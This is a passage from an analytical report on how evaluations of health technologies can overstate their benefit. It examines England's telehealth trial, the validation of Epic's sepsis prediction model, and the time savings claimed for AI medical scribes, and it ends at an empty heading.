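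The most important assumption was that the fall in mortality contributed nothing to the QALY gain. Henderson and colleagues calculated QALYs from the answers of patients who completed the study, and stopped at 12 months. Suppose the fall was real, and each patient saved lived three more years at 60% of full health, a gain of 1.8 QALYs. With 37 such patients in every 1,000, the average gain rises from 0.012 to about 0.079 QALYs. Adding usual care for those extra years, at about £5,600 a year, raises the extra cost from £1,100 to about £1,720 per patient. The cost per QALY is then about £22,000, inside NICE's limit. The three years and the 60% are invented, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on an effect that nobody could explain. Henderson and colleagues suggested modelling that effect over a longer period.

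The researchers also tested whether telehealth might become cheaper. An 80% cut in equipment prices brought the cost per QALY down to £52,000. If each monitoring centre also looked after 1,000 patients without hiring more central staff, the cost fell to £12,000. This best case assumed that patients would do just as well in the busier service. The price cut had some basis, because similar equipment in North America cost between 10% and 50% of what the English sites had paid.

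The organisational strand had reported in November 2012, and the industry news site Telecare Aware summarised the results. The trial's rules had made it harder for the sites to share lessons and adapt the service to local conditions. The trial may therefore have understated what telehealth could do once staff had improved it, although nobody tested a more flexible version.

### Why the Department did not wait

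The Department was open about the figures being partial, calling them "early headline findings" and saying that it was still waiting for the telecare results. The Department of Health's *Telehealth trial shows early success* (2011), published 11 days later, added that the academic papers were in peer review. The Department wanted to help "as many people as possible, as early as possible", which is a serious reason to publish early. If telehealth really prevented 37 deaths a year among every 1,000 patients, withholding the results for six months would have led to avoidable deaths. The percentages also did not change in peer review.

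Public statements soon left out the caution. On the day of the release the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, told MPs of "dramatic benefits" in an evaluation of about 6,000 patients, according to the Commons record in Parallel Parliament's *Life Sciences* (2011). That was roughly twice the number in the telehealth trial, because it included the telecare patients, whose results were not ready. The Independent's *Cameron plans early access to new drugs for patients* reports that the prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success". MediWales' *Medilink UK and Industry back Government drive to improve three million Lives* (2011) quotes an industry representative as saying the trials had improved patients' experience and reduced cost, before the evaluation had reported on either.

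In January 2012 the Department signed an agreement with the telehealth and telecare industry to take the technology from a few thousand users to millions, according to Digital Health's *3millionlives concordat signed* (2012). On 7 March the care services minister, Paul Burstow, called the evidence compelling, adding "and we haven't even started to delve into the detail yet" (*2nd international congress on telehealth and telecare*, the published text of his speech). Pulse reported that he also said telehealth could save the NHS up to £1.2 billion over five years. On 8 March the trial's economists presented a provisional cost of £88,000 per QALY.

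The trial's researchers had no part in the Department's documents. Greenhalgh, whose study of the Summary Care Record appears in the previous section, complained to the BMJ of a "substantial mismatch" between the researchers' cautious paper and the Department's claims. The researchers replied in the BMJ that they had favoured peer review first. They said their contract prevented the Department from withholding permission to publish, but it did not stop the Department from publishing before them.

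The Department wanted a favourable answer from the start. *Policy experiments* (Ettelt and Mays, 2013) quotes a 2006 document in which the Department expected the demonstrators to "help us prove the business case" for changing services. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) draws on interviews with 31 officials, evaluators and local managers from three pilot programmes, including this one. It found that the demonstrators were supposed to test telehealth, show other areas how to use it and encourage its spread, all at once. Officials chose a randomised trial partly because they expected it to persuade sceptical doctors. An organisation already promoting a technology has a strong reason to publish good results as soon as they arrive, and little reason to wait for results that may complicate them.

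The order of publication would have mattered even if every figure had been accurate. In December 2011 ministers could cite results on mortality and hospital use, and people heard that telehealth worked and saved money. If the £92,000 figure had come out first, opponents could have dismissed telehealth using a calculation that left out its largest apparent benefit. A funder that needs to release results early could reduce the distortion by publishing the main outcome with absolute figures and confidence intervals, listing the parts of the evaluation still to come, and delaying any purchasing plan until the costs are known.

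### What became of the three million

The Department said from the beginning that three million was "not a national target or a government guarantee of delivery". It expected suppliers to create the market and local organisations to do the buying. The campaign, 3millionlives, still aimed to have that many people using telehealth or telecare by 2017. Lansley's successor, Jeremy Hunt, chose seven "pathfinder" areas that were each to enrol 10,000 people in telehealth during 2013. By September only one had invited bids from suppliers and none had enrolled close to 10,000 people, according to Digital Health's *3millionlives industry group axed* (2013).

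Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review* reported that Worcestershire, the only area that had invited bids, gave up after failing to find a supplier willing to "share risk". Suppliers who were sure of the savings might have accepted payment that depended on them, but even they could have hesitated, because the savings also depended on how local doctors and hospitals behaved. Another area lost its funding when new local commissioners, the officials who buy care for the NHS, did not think the scheme was worth the money.

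In Pulse's *Flagship telehealth scheme ‘cost £92,000 per QALY’*, the Department's spokesperson still defended the plan, calling the economic study "only one part of a much wider study" and repeating the 45% fall in deaths. The spokesperson argued that buying a few devices at a high price would not cut costs, but buying at scale would. The economists' best case gives this some support. However, the headlines of December 2011 also reported only one part of the wider study.

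NHS England took over the campaign in April 2013 and widened it that autumn to include telemedicine and telecoaching, according to Digital Health's *3millionlives delivery plan by April* (2013). Patients may well benefit from coaching by telephone, but counting those patients would have made it easier to reach three million people by including services that the trial had not tested. The telecare results did not support the campaign either, as Pulse reported a cost of £297,000 per QALY.

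NHS England scrapped the pathfinders, and by October 2014 it had renamed the campaign Technology Enabled Care Services, according to Digital Health's *Keogh calls for TECS support* (2014). The new programme offered local commissioners help choosing, buying and evaluating the technology.

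## The Epic sepsis model and accuracy as a stand-in for benefit

The telehealth researchers counted deaths and hospital admissions. By contrast, when hundreds of American hospitals began using Epic's software to predict sepsis, there was little published evidence on whether it worked, and Epic's information sheet described its accuracy. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early, but doctors often cannot be sure of the diagnosis until sepsis is well advanced, so a tool that warned them a few hours sooner could save many lives.

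Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to a large share of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model weighs vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other details in a patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

Evaluators use three measures to judge such a score:

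Sensitivity = patients with sepsis who triggered an alert ÷ all patients with sepsis

Positive predictive value = patients with sepsis who triggered an alert ÷ all patients who triggered an alert

AUROC = the chance that a patient with sepsis has a higher score than a patient without it

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.5 for a score no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity and usually causes more false alarms, but the AUROC stays the same because it measures how well the score ranks patients across all thresholds.

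### What the alerts caught at Michigan

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied data for building the model. Testing a model on patients from somewhere new is called *external validation*. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, their figures give these counts:

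| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Several news reports misread the AUROC and said that the tool was right 63% of the time. At this threshold, it classified about 80% of stays correctly, but software that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time because most patients do not have sepsis. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a tool that looks for an uncommon condition.

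Of the 843 sepsis patients the Epic model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics; doctors were already treating the others. The model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) quotes Anand Habib, a doctor who saw warnings two or three times a day for a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. Habib thought the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

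Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the study had not allowed for the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and its view that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 1,709 cases it missed in the study, and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.63. Epic's comparison with older warning systems was a better defence. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company says its model found more of the patients with sepsis than a common checklist did, while raising alerts for 27% fewer patients. A hospital may therefore gain by replacing a worse alarm with this one, even if the new one is poor.

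The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 in one group of nine hospitals, and that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The shortfall was not inevitable, since Epic's tool for predicting which patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside tests, close to the company's own figure of 0.80.

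### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Hospitals bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised might not count as a case. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

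The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The score jumps at 10:15, and at 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares the score with the definition will record a correct prediction 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because the data used to make the prediction already contains information about the answer.

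Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy with all its scores, then removed the later ones:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
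| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians' first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% means that an early alert gave almost no information about who had it. Someone promoting the software could still have accurately quoted the figure in the top row.

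The bottom row may somewhat understate the Epic model's performance. A doctor can order a blood test without suspecting sepsis, and any model has less information to work with early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, which suggests it relied partly on the orders.

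### Who had a reason to measure outcomes

In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the investigation and Epic's response. Through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, hospitals that adopted the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Epic confirmed that the programme required a sepsis prediction model, but said joining was voluntary and hospitals could use another supplier's model or their own. The payment figures come from STAT's reporting.

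Epic's payments rewarded hospitals for installing the tool, much as the federal government's meaningful-use payments had rewarded the use of electronic records. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard specialist in health law, objected that Epic could then advertise adoption rates it had paid for. To other hospitals, a high adoption rate would also look like evidence that the tool worked.

Epic had little commercial reason to run a trial that might show no benefit. It did not charge for the model, so a hospital had no purchase to justify and might never write a business case or list the benefits it expected. Medicare judged hospitals partly on whether they gave sepsis treatment promptly, which gave them more reason to be seen acting on sepsis than to find out whether the alert helped. MedCity News reported that many hospital algorithms had received no review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which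 regulates medical devices. The people who did check were university researchers with access to their own hospital's records.

Epic did cite evidence about patients, telling Becker's that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health, a hospital group, and by 7% at Yale after they introduced the model. These gains may be real, but a sepsis alert can lower the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die. With the alert, staff look harder and diagnose 25 more patients with milder sepsis, all of whom would have survived anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 16%, a relative fall of 20%, but 20 patients still die. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, raise this problem about a published before-and-after study of the model, in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by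 44%.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a more flexible kind of model, and a hospital can train it on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
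|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version was a large improvement and beat the old one at every site. At three of the four sites, its AUROC was within or above the 0.83 to 0.86 range that Epic had reported, and at Michigan it was just below. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians' first relevant orders, so the model's performance no longer depended mainly on clinicians having already acted.

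The table also shows that the AUROC is a poor guide to the burden on staff. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that evaluators usually judge only the highest score in each visit. When Wong and colleagues (2026) counted every score above the threshold, only one in 21 to 35 was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

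The 2026 validation has weaknesses that could make the model look more accurate than it is. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Their definition also required a clinician to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed would therefore count as not having it, and an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this and note that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions.

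Dutta and colleagues avoided that feedback by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, so that clinicians never saw the scores. Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. They published all three results, but a hospital or supplier that wanted good news could quote only the 0.94 and still be accurate. The model still performed well when they used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or cultures. Under the definition used to train it, though, the AUROC fell to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

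According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Whether patients did better

Neither of these validations measured whether the alerts helped patients, which is typical. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts looked at the results in real care.

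The best test of Epic's model used the original version. In 2019 MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomised emergency patients so that staff saw the alerts for some and not for others. The analysis covered 598 patients, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that patients whose alerts were shown waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. So a model that performed badly at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. MetroHealth explains that the alert also went to pharmacists, so some of the gain may have come from involving them. At another emergency department, a retrospective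 study found that the model made no difference to the time to antibiotics, according to Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022).

Studies of rival tools have also found benefits. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced an alert for nurses. The hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, though other changes at the hospitals between 2021 and 2023 could account for some of the fall. A study of another alert, in five hospitals, also reported lower mortality, but it was not randomised either.

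A randomised trial in Thailand tested a model with an AUROC of 0.93. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The less accurate Epic model had saved about 40 minutes in Cleveland, where patients had been waiting three hours. How much an alert can help depends on how slow care was without it, which the AUROC does not measure.

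A sepsis alert helps only if it arrives before the doctor suspects sepsis, the doctor believes it, and the patient is treated sooner as a result. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that advice shown after a doctor has entered an order may be unnecessary. They add that even a wrong suggestion can prompt a useful test, so accuracy can understate a tool's value as well as overstate it.

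The Michigan counts allow a rough estimate of the alerts' benefit and the staff time they used. If staff had acted on half of the 183 useful alerts and given antibiotics three hours sooner, and 10% of those patients would otherwise have died, the alerts would have prevented about one death over ten months. This estimate relies on research cited by Dutta and colleagues that links each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If each of the 6,128 false alarms took ten minutes to check, they would have used about 1,000 hours of staff time. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile, but the alerts would be harder to justify if the alarms kept repeating, drew nurses away from sicker patients or led to unnecessary antibiotics. Routine reports rarely record these harms, and even a high AUROC cannot show whether they occurred.

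MetroHealth's method of showing an alert for some patients and silencing it for others could settle much of the question of whether sepsis alerts help patients. But hospitals need to do this early. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

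## AI scribes: time saved as doctors report it and as computers log it

Hospitals pay for *AI scribes*, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note, whereas they did not pay extra for Epic's sepsis model. An interview on the website of NIHCM, an American health care foundation, gives the price as $300 to $500 per user a month, so a thousand licences would cost $3.6 million to $6 million a year. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 70% of doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were using a scribe by 2026.

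To use an AI scribe at UCSF, a doctor asks the patient's permission and starts a recording on a smartphone. The software transcribes the speech, identifies who said what, and uses a language model to write a draft note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care.

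Evaluators measure a scribe's effect by asking doctors how much time they think it saves them, by taking the time spent on notes from the record system's audit logs, or by counting completed work, such as visits and bills.

The logs can also be inaccurate. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops counting time after five seconds without activity. If a doctor reads a draft for half a minute without touching the mouse, the system records almost none of that time. A scribe replaces typing, which the system records, with reading, which it records only in part, so the logs may overstate the time saved. But they also leave out the effort of remembering a conversation while typing it up, and a scribe may remove much of that effort.

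### Five minutes a visit

The best-known claim comes from Microsoft, which sells a scribe called DAX Copilot. Its *DAX Copilot* page gives an average saving of five minutes per clinician per encounter, based on the company's own survey of 879 clinicians at 340 organisations in July 2024. That is an average of fewer than three clinicians per organisation, and Microsoft does not explain how it chose them.

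Microsoft soon repeated the claim without saying that it came from a survey. *400+ healthcare organizations adopt Microsoft's DAX Copilot* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wrote in his annual letter that October that clinicians "save more than five minutes per patient encounter". When Microsoft (2025) launched the product's successor, Dragon Copilot, it again referred to "clinicians reporting five minutes saved" and cited the survey in a footnote. The company's page for British clinicians repeats the American figure.

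Customers' own claims can rest on even less evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI* reports that clinicians at a New Jersey hospital system saved 4.15 minutes per patient, according to a Microsoft survey of 30 users. The hospital system estimated that this added up to an hour or more a day for each clinician.

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated primary care visits. Savings in working clinics have been much smaller.

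### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%.

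Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, but the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. These results do not establish that Nabla is the better product. The team's earlier paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly and finds a difference of borderline statistical significance.

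UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors in the Nabla group spent an average of 4 minutes 30 seconds on each note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a fall of 41 seconds. In the control group, which had no scribe, the time fell by 18 seconds. Without a control group, all 41 seconds would have been attributed to Nabla, but the comparison supports a saving of about 23 seconds. Microsoft's five minutes is also longer than the Nabla group's average time for a whole note before the trial.

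Doctors with Nabla recorded fewer than a third of their visits. If the 23-second average saving covers all visits and the tool changed nothing in the unrecorded ones, it saved about 78 seconds per recorded visit. That is worthwhile for a doctor who records every patient, but a hospital that pays by the month saves an average of 23 seconds per visit.

The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, had a different aim, and the team chose well-being as its main outcome in advance. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how the team gave 66 clinicians a scribe from the company Abridge in three groups, starting in weeks 1, 7 and 13. Clinicians still waiting served as the comparison, as in the stepped-wedge design proposed for the NHS.

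Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, while professional fulfilment rose, but not significantly. Clinicians typically used the scribe for 71% of their notes, which may explain why they saved more time than the doctors at UCLA.

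The result for after-hours work is much weaker. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the scribe cut this work by an average of 30 minutes. But Afshar and Baumann show in their slides that a few extreme values produced much of that figure. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer significant. The saving in note time barely changed in a similar check.

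### Sixteen minutes per what?

The largest controlled comparison, by Rotenstein and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. The study used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change among clinicians without a scribe from the change among those with one. Clinicians with access to a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall.

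2 Minute Medicine, which summarises research for doctors, reported these savings as "per encounter", but the paper gives them per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Eight hours could hold 16 half-hour visits, and saving 16 minutes on each would total more than four hours, whereas the clinicians had been spending only about 2.7 hours on documentation in that time. Spread over those 16 visits, the actual saving is about one minute each.

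A total in hours can mislead in the opposite way, by making a small saving sound large. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that scribe users at Kaiser Permanente saved 15,700 hours in a year. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) gives almost the same total for only ten weeks. Medical Economics reports that 7,260 Kaiser doctors used scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters over 14 months. If the 15,700 hours cover roughly that period, the saving was about 23 seconds per encounter, or two hours per doctor in a year.

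The JAMA comparison also shows how a control group can strengthen the evidence for a product. Documentation time rose by almost seven minutes per eight scheduled hours among clinicians without a scribe. A hospital that tracked only its scribe users would have missed this increase and underestimated the time saved.

At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to have the tool, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The two groups had followed mostly similar trends beforehand, which makes the result more credible. Total record time fell by less than time spent on notes, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the time they saved to check drafts or answer messages. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

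Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week and brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare's rates. That does not cover a licence costing $300 to $500. Rotenstein and colleagues call their revenue estimate conservative, and they did not include the cost of the scribes. None of the health systems had required clinicians to see more patients, so a hospital that did might earn more, but with drawbacks for doctors that are discussed below.

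### Feeling faster

It is odd that doctors report such large time savings when the logged savings are so small. To compare the two, Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, surveyed 252 UCSF doctors about 90 days after they started using a scribe and matched each answer to that doctor's logs.

Of these doctors, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. But the researchers found no significant association between how much time a doctor thought the scribe saved and how much the logged time had changed. They estimated that a doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying the scribe "significantly" reduced documentation time, compared with 42.5% for a doctor whose logged time had fallen by 20 minutes per scheduled hour. Software developers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them.

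The doctors were right as a group. Logged documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, although without a control group it is unclear how much of the fall the scribe caused. Over eight hours the fall would be about 39 minutes, more than twice the saving in the JAMA comparison, which included UCSF. But individual doctors' answers were a poor guide to who had benefited. Doctors who had been slow at writing notes gained most, so a hospital that gave licences to the most enthusiastic doctors might miss those with the most time to save.

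In Hawaii, Harvey and colleagues ran a three-month pilot with 79 clinicians and reported surveys and logs side by side:

| Measure | Who it covers | Before | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reporting 8 or more hours a week in the record outside clinic hours | All 79 | 25 | 6 |
| Clinicians reporting burnout | All 79 | 47 | 40 (not significant) |
| Logged time in notes per appointment | 45 high users | 7.1 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
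| Logged after-hours time per day | 45 high users | 27.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes (not significant) |

The first row shows a 76% fall. The last shows a fall of 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, which could easily have arisen by chance. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the scribe reduced time spent in the record outside working hours.

Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about work outside clinic hours, while the log counted weekday work only before 7:00 and after 17:30. A doctor whose clinic ended at 16:00 and who then wrote notes until 17:30 would report an hour and a half that the log did not count. The clinicians also answered under their own names, in a pilot their employer had arranged with the supplier, which may have encouraged favourable replies. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged the time, or that less mental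 effort felt like less time.

### Counting only the keenest users

The two lower rows of the Hawaii table leave out 34 of the 79 clinicians, because Harvey and colleagues analysed logs only for those who used the scribe in at least 60% of their notes. Rotenstein and colleagues reported every adopter first and then divided them by use, which shows how much the choice matters:

| Clinicians with a scribe | Number | Documentation time saved per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits a week |
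|---|---|---|---|
| Used it in at least half of their notes | 577 | 27.3 minutes | 1.02 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 1,232 | 9.8 minutes | 0.20 (not significant) |
| All | 1,809 | 16.0 minutes | 0.49 |

Only 32% of adopters were high users. A hospital that multiplied 27.3 minutes by all its licences would overstate the saving by about 70%.

A second problem, which knowing the number of high users does not fix, is that people keep using a tool that suits them. If a scribe saved half of its users ten minutes a day and took up ten more minutes of the other half's day until they gave it up, an analysis of the remaining users would show a ten-minute saving and leave out the doctors who had lost time. The hospital's average saving would be five minutes at most.

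High users' results are still useful for showing what the tool might do for people who take to it. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* reports Rotenstein's view that hospital leaders should pay most attention to these subgroups when deciding who gets a licence. That is sensible if the hospital can identify the likely high users before it pays for everyone. It should not assume that training will enable the other 68% to save 27 minutes.

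Preiksaitis and colleagues offer some evidence that the benefit depends more on use than on the type of doctor. They analysed 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford, where doctors decided for each visit whether to use DAX Copilot. The scribe saved 72.6 seconds of documentation time per visit during the shift, and heavy and light users saved similar amounts each time they used it. After-shift documentation time rose by 9 seconds.

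According to the paper's abstract, this saving would come to about 24 minutes per eight-hour shift if a doctor used the scribe for all 20 patients. But doctors used it for only 18.2% of visits, so the average saving was about four and a half minutes per shift. They also tended to choose less urgent cases and telemedicine visits. Preiksaitis and colleagues adjusted for these differences and checked that unrelated tasks, such as entering orders, had not also become faster. So the saving is probably real for the visits doctors chose, but it may not hold for sicker patients.

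### Whether less strain is the real benefit

A doctor who no longer has to type while a patient talks may finish work at the same time as before but be less tired. Rotenstein told TechTarget that the technology was "not just about going home a little bit earlier" and described the pleasure of listening to patients without worrying about missing a detail. On this view, time saved is the wrong measure for evaluating scribes.

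The evidence that AI scribes improve doctors' well-being is better than the evidence for most of the claims about time. In Wisconsin, exhaustion fell in a randomised trial that had named well-being as its main outcome. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% compared with the control group, including among DAX users, who had saved no significant time. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm this. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed only 20 patients, who described doctors as more attentive. A quality-improvement study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, summarised in the urgent care journal JUCM, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no control group.

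All these results come from questionnaires filled in by people who knew whether they had the scribe, and most had volunteered for it. Doctors eager to try a tool may feel better because they got it, or worse because they were put in the control group, and randomisation cannot remove either effect. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of mental demand nearly halved, but the fall in burnout was not significant. The JAMA comparison did not measure burnout.

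A hospital can avoid some of these problems by checking what doctors do. In Microsoft's survey, 62% of clinicians said they were less likely to leave their organisation, and burnout costs American health care an estimated $4.6 billion a year in staff turnover and reduced hours, according to Ekstrom. A hospital could compare resignations and sick leave among doctors with and without scribes, although detecting a difference might take several years and many doctors.

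Reducing doctors' strain is a good reason to buy a scribe, but a hospital that cites well-being only after finding that the scribe saved little time invites the same doubt as any programme that changes its goals late. The Wisconsin team avoided that doubt by choosing its outcomes in advance.

### Errors in the notes

Benefits reports on AI scribes usually include the minutes saved but not the mistakes. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one case of mild harm to a patient. In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians gave 23 of 494 drafts one of the two lowest scores for accuracy. If those drafts were typical, about 1,200 of the pilot's 25,600 notes had serious problems before a doctor corrected them.

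It is hard to establish how many errors remained afterwards. Omissions are harder for a doctor to notice than false sentences because they are not on the screen, and a doctor who trusts the tool may stop looking. GAO, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, points out that some scribes do not keep the recording, which makes it harder to check the note later. In Hawaii, the supplier deleted recordings after 30 days.

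The Wisconsin team did check the quality of the notes, using software to score a sample of 7,966. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and thoroughness 4.57, though an average can conceal a few dangerous notes. Afshar and Baumann also monitor documentation measures over rolling two-week periods, because the supplier can change the scribe without notice. This protects hospitals if the tool gets worse, and would also detect improvements since the trials of 2024 and 2025.

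Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of scribes in use. None had systematically compared AI-written notes with human ones, used a validated questionnaire to measure how well doctors and patients communicated, or checked whether the tool worked equally well across languages. Accuracy also tends to fall as visits become more complicated. Ekstrom does not claim that scribes are harming these patients, but says hospitals could find out and have rarely published an answer.

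### More expensive visits

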